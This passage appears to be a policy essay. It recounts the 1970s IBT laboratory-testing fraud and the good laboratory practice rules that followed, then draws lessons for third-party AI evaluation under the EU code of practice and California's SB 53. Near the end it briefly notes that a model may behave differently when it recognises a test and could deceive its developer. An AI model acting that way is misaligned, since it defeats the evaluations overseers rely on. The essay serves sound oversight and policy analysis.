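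IBT grew quickly after 1970, when the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to require more studies of pesticides. The Amicus Journal's *Faking it* (1983) puts IBT's annual revenue at close to $2 million in the mid-1960s and more than $9.5 million by 1976. IBT took on far more work than it could handle. In one room, which staff called "the Swamp", a faulty watering system soaked the cages, and 80% of the animals in a two-year study died. Technicians threw away bodies too rotten to examine and secretly replaced dead animals with live ones.

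IBT also invented data. Philip Smith, a technician, was writing up a study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn when he found that nobody had done the final blood and urine tests, so he left those tables blank. The finished report contained normal results for both, above his forged signature. In a study of an antibacterial chemical used in soap, a pathologist found damage to rats' testicles. IBT's president removed the finding and had the report say that the tissue had decomposed too badly to examine.

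Some customers were victims, including Syntex, which made Naprosyn. It complained about the report and didn't learn until 1976 that IBT had ended the study early. Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, was much more involved. One of its scientists, Paul Wright, left to run IBT's rat studies, including Monsanto's own, and returned in 1972. Rosner and Markowitz describe how in 1975 a Monsanto manager asked IBT to stop calling one chemical "slightly tumorigenic" and write that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed. Both historians have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, but they rely largely on the company's internal documents.

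In April 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, uncovered the fraud during random checks of studies that companies had submitted. Senate hearings had recently exposed false data elsewhere in the drug industry. Gross noticed that none of the rats in the Naprosyn study had developed cancer, although some old rats always do. He went to IBT to see the original records, which listed some of the same rats as dead in one section and alive in another. In 1983 a federal court convicted three former IBT officials, including Wright, of fraud.

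IBT was able to sell false results because many customers needed a report that regulators would accept, and regulators rarely looked at the data behind it. An accurate study that found a danger could be worth less to a customer than a careless one that found none.

### What the laboratory rules changed

FDA was already concerned about laboratories before Gross reached IBT. *Regulation of animal care and research* reports that inspections in 1975 found untrained staff, missing data and customers who never checked their contractors' work. Congress responded by giving FDA $16 million and 600 new posts. The agency proposed rules on good laboratory practice in 1976 and completed them in 1978 (Peterson, *FDA GLP Regulations*), and they took effect in June 1979 (FDA, 2001). EPA (1983) linked its own version of the rules directly to the allegations against IBT, whose data EPA had relied on to register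 pesticides that later needed lengthy retesting.

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) requires each study to have a written plan and one scientist responsible for the whole of it. The laboratory must archive the original data. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people doing the study, inspects the work in progress, compares the final report with the data and signs a statement listing its inspection dates. If a laboratory refuses to let FDA inspect it, FDA won't consider its studies. FDA can also disqualify a laboratory.

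Under these rules, anyone inventing the blood results would also have had to invent matching records, and someone outside the study would have had to miss or hide the problem. By 1984, FDA inspectors found that a large majority of toxicology laboratories were following the rules, though that doesn't show how much fraud remained. The rules still let the customer choose and pay the laboratory, and a laboratory could follow all of them while running a badly chosen test that measured something unimportant.

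AI testers could adopt much of this cheaply. They could record the exact version of the model and save every prompt and reply, so that another team could rerun part of the test. Even a few random checks could expose faked results. If a tester had faked 20% of its evaluations, checking ten at random would give an 89% chance of finding at least one fake. Rules like these would also create a market for secure logs and software that compares reports with transcripts, but not for better ways of detecting deception.

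IBT is also a warning about introducing requirements too quickly. If a law suddenly made every large AI developer buy an outside assessment, there might be too few qualified testers. Developers facing a deadline would then have good reason to hire whoever promised a report on time.

### What AI law asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to creating such demand. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for the most serious risks. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception avoids forcing developers to hire unqualified evaluators, but it also weakens the requirement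 when qualified ones are scarce.

The code lists suitable methods, including red teaming, simulations and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and lets developers choose the tools. It also calls for signatories to give outside evaluators free access to models after release. That would help testers who already have funding, but nobody has to pay them for the work.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used very little outside testing can comply by saying so. Connecticut's law on private verifiers so far provides only for a pilot.

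It is hard to tell whether these laws have led labs to buy particular tools. Frontier labs were using METR and Apollo Research before the EU code existed, and OpenAI's embedded assessments followed a security breach and a public promise. The evidence is better for tools sold to ordinary businesses. SecureIQLab used the AI Act's August 2026 deadline to promote its guardrail tests, and Anaconda bought Enkrypt partly for its compliance features. Businesses facing a legal deadline seem to buy logs, reports and filters first, as they do in computer security. None of these examples shows new demand for methods that search a model's internals for deception.

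### No approval and no agreed endpoint

The biggest difference from the drug market is that most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. If the company leaves out a required safety study, it may lose years of revenue, so it will pay a lot for a study that the regulator trusts. For an AI developer, an outside test can delay the release or produce bad publicity, and developers often face no penalty for skipping it.

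Suppose a product will earn $1 billion a year and a required test costs $5 million. A drug company that can't sell without the test will pay for it even if doing so brings the product to market only two days sooner, since each day of sales is worth about $2.7 million. An AI developer that can sell without the test will pay for it only if it expects the test to prevent at least $5 million of its own losses. Law could give AI developers a similar incentive without setting up an AI version of the FDA, for example by letting a regulator stop the sale of a model that hadn't had a required test.

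The other difference, which would remain even with such a law, is that AI safety has no measure equivalent to patients' survival in a cancer trial. Drug regulators and companies broadly agree on what such a trial should measure, because survival is easy to observe and everyone cares about it. Testers can count successful jailbreaks of a model, but a low count is weak evidence about whether the model would deceive its developer. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test, which a rat can't do. And a developer can change a model or give it new tools the week after a test, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

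A regulator that required AI tests today would have to choose among measures whose value is still disputed. Jailbreak counts and tests of dangerous knowledge would be the easiest to require, because several companies already sell them and can produce a score quickly. Vendors would then have a strong reason to improve those tests, but less reason to find out whether a good score means a model is safe.
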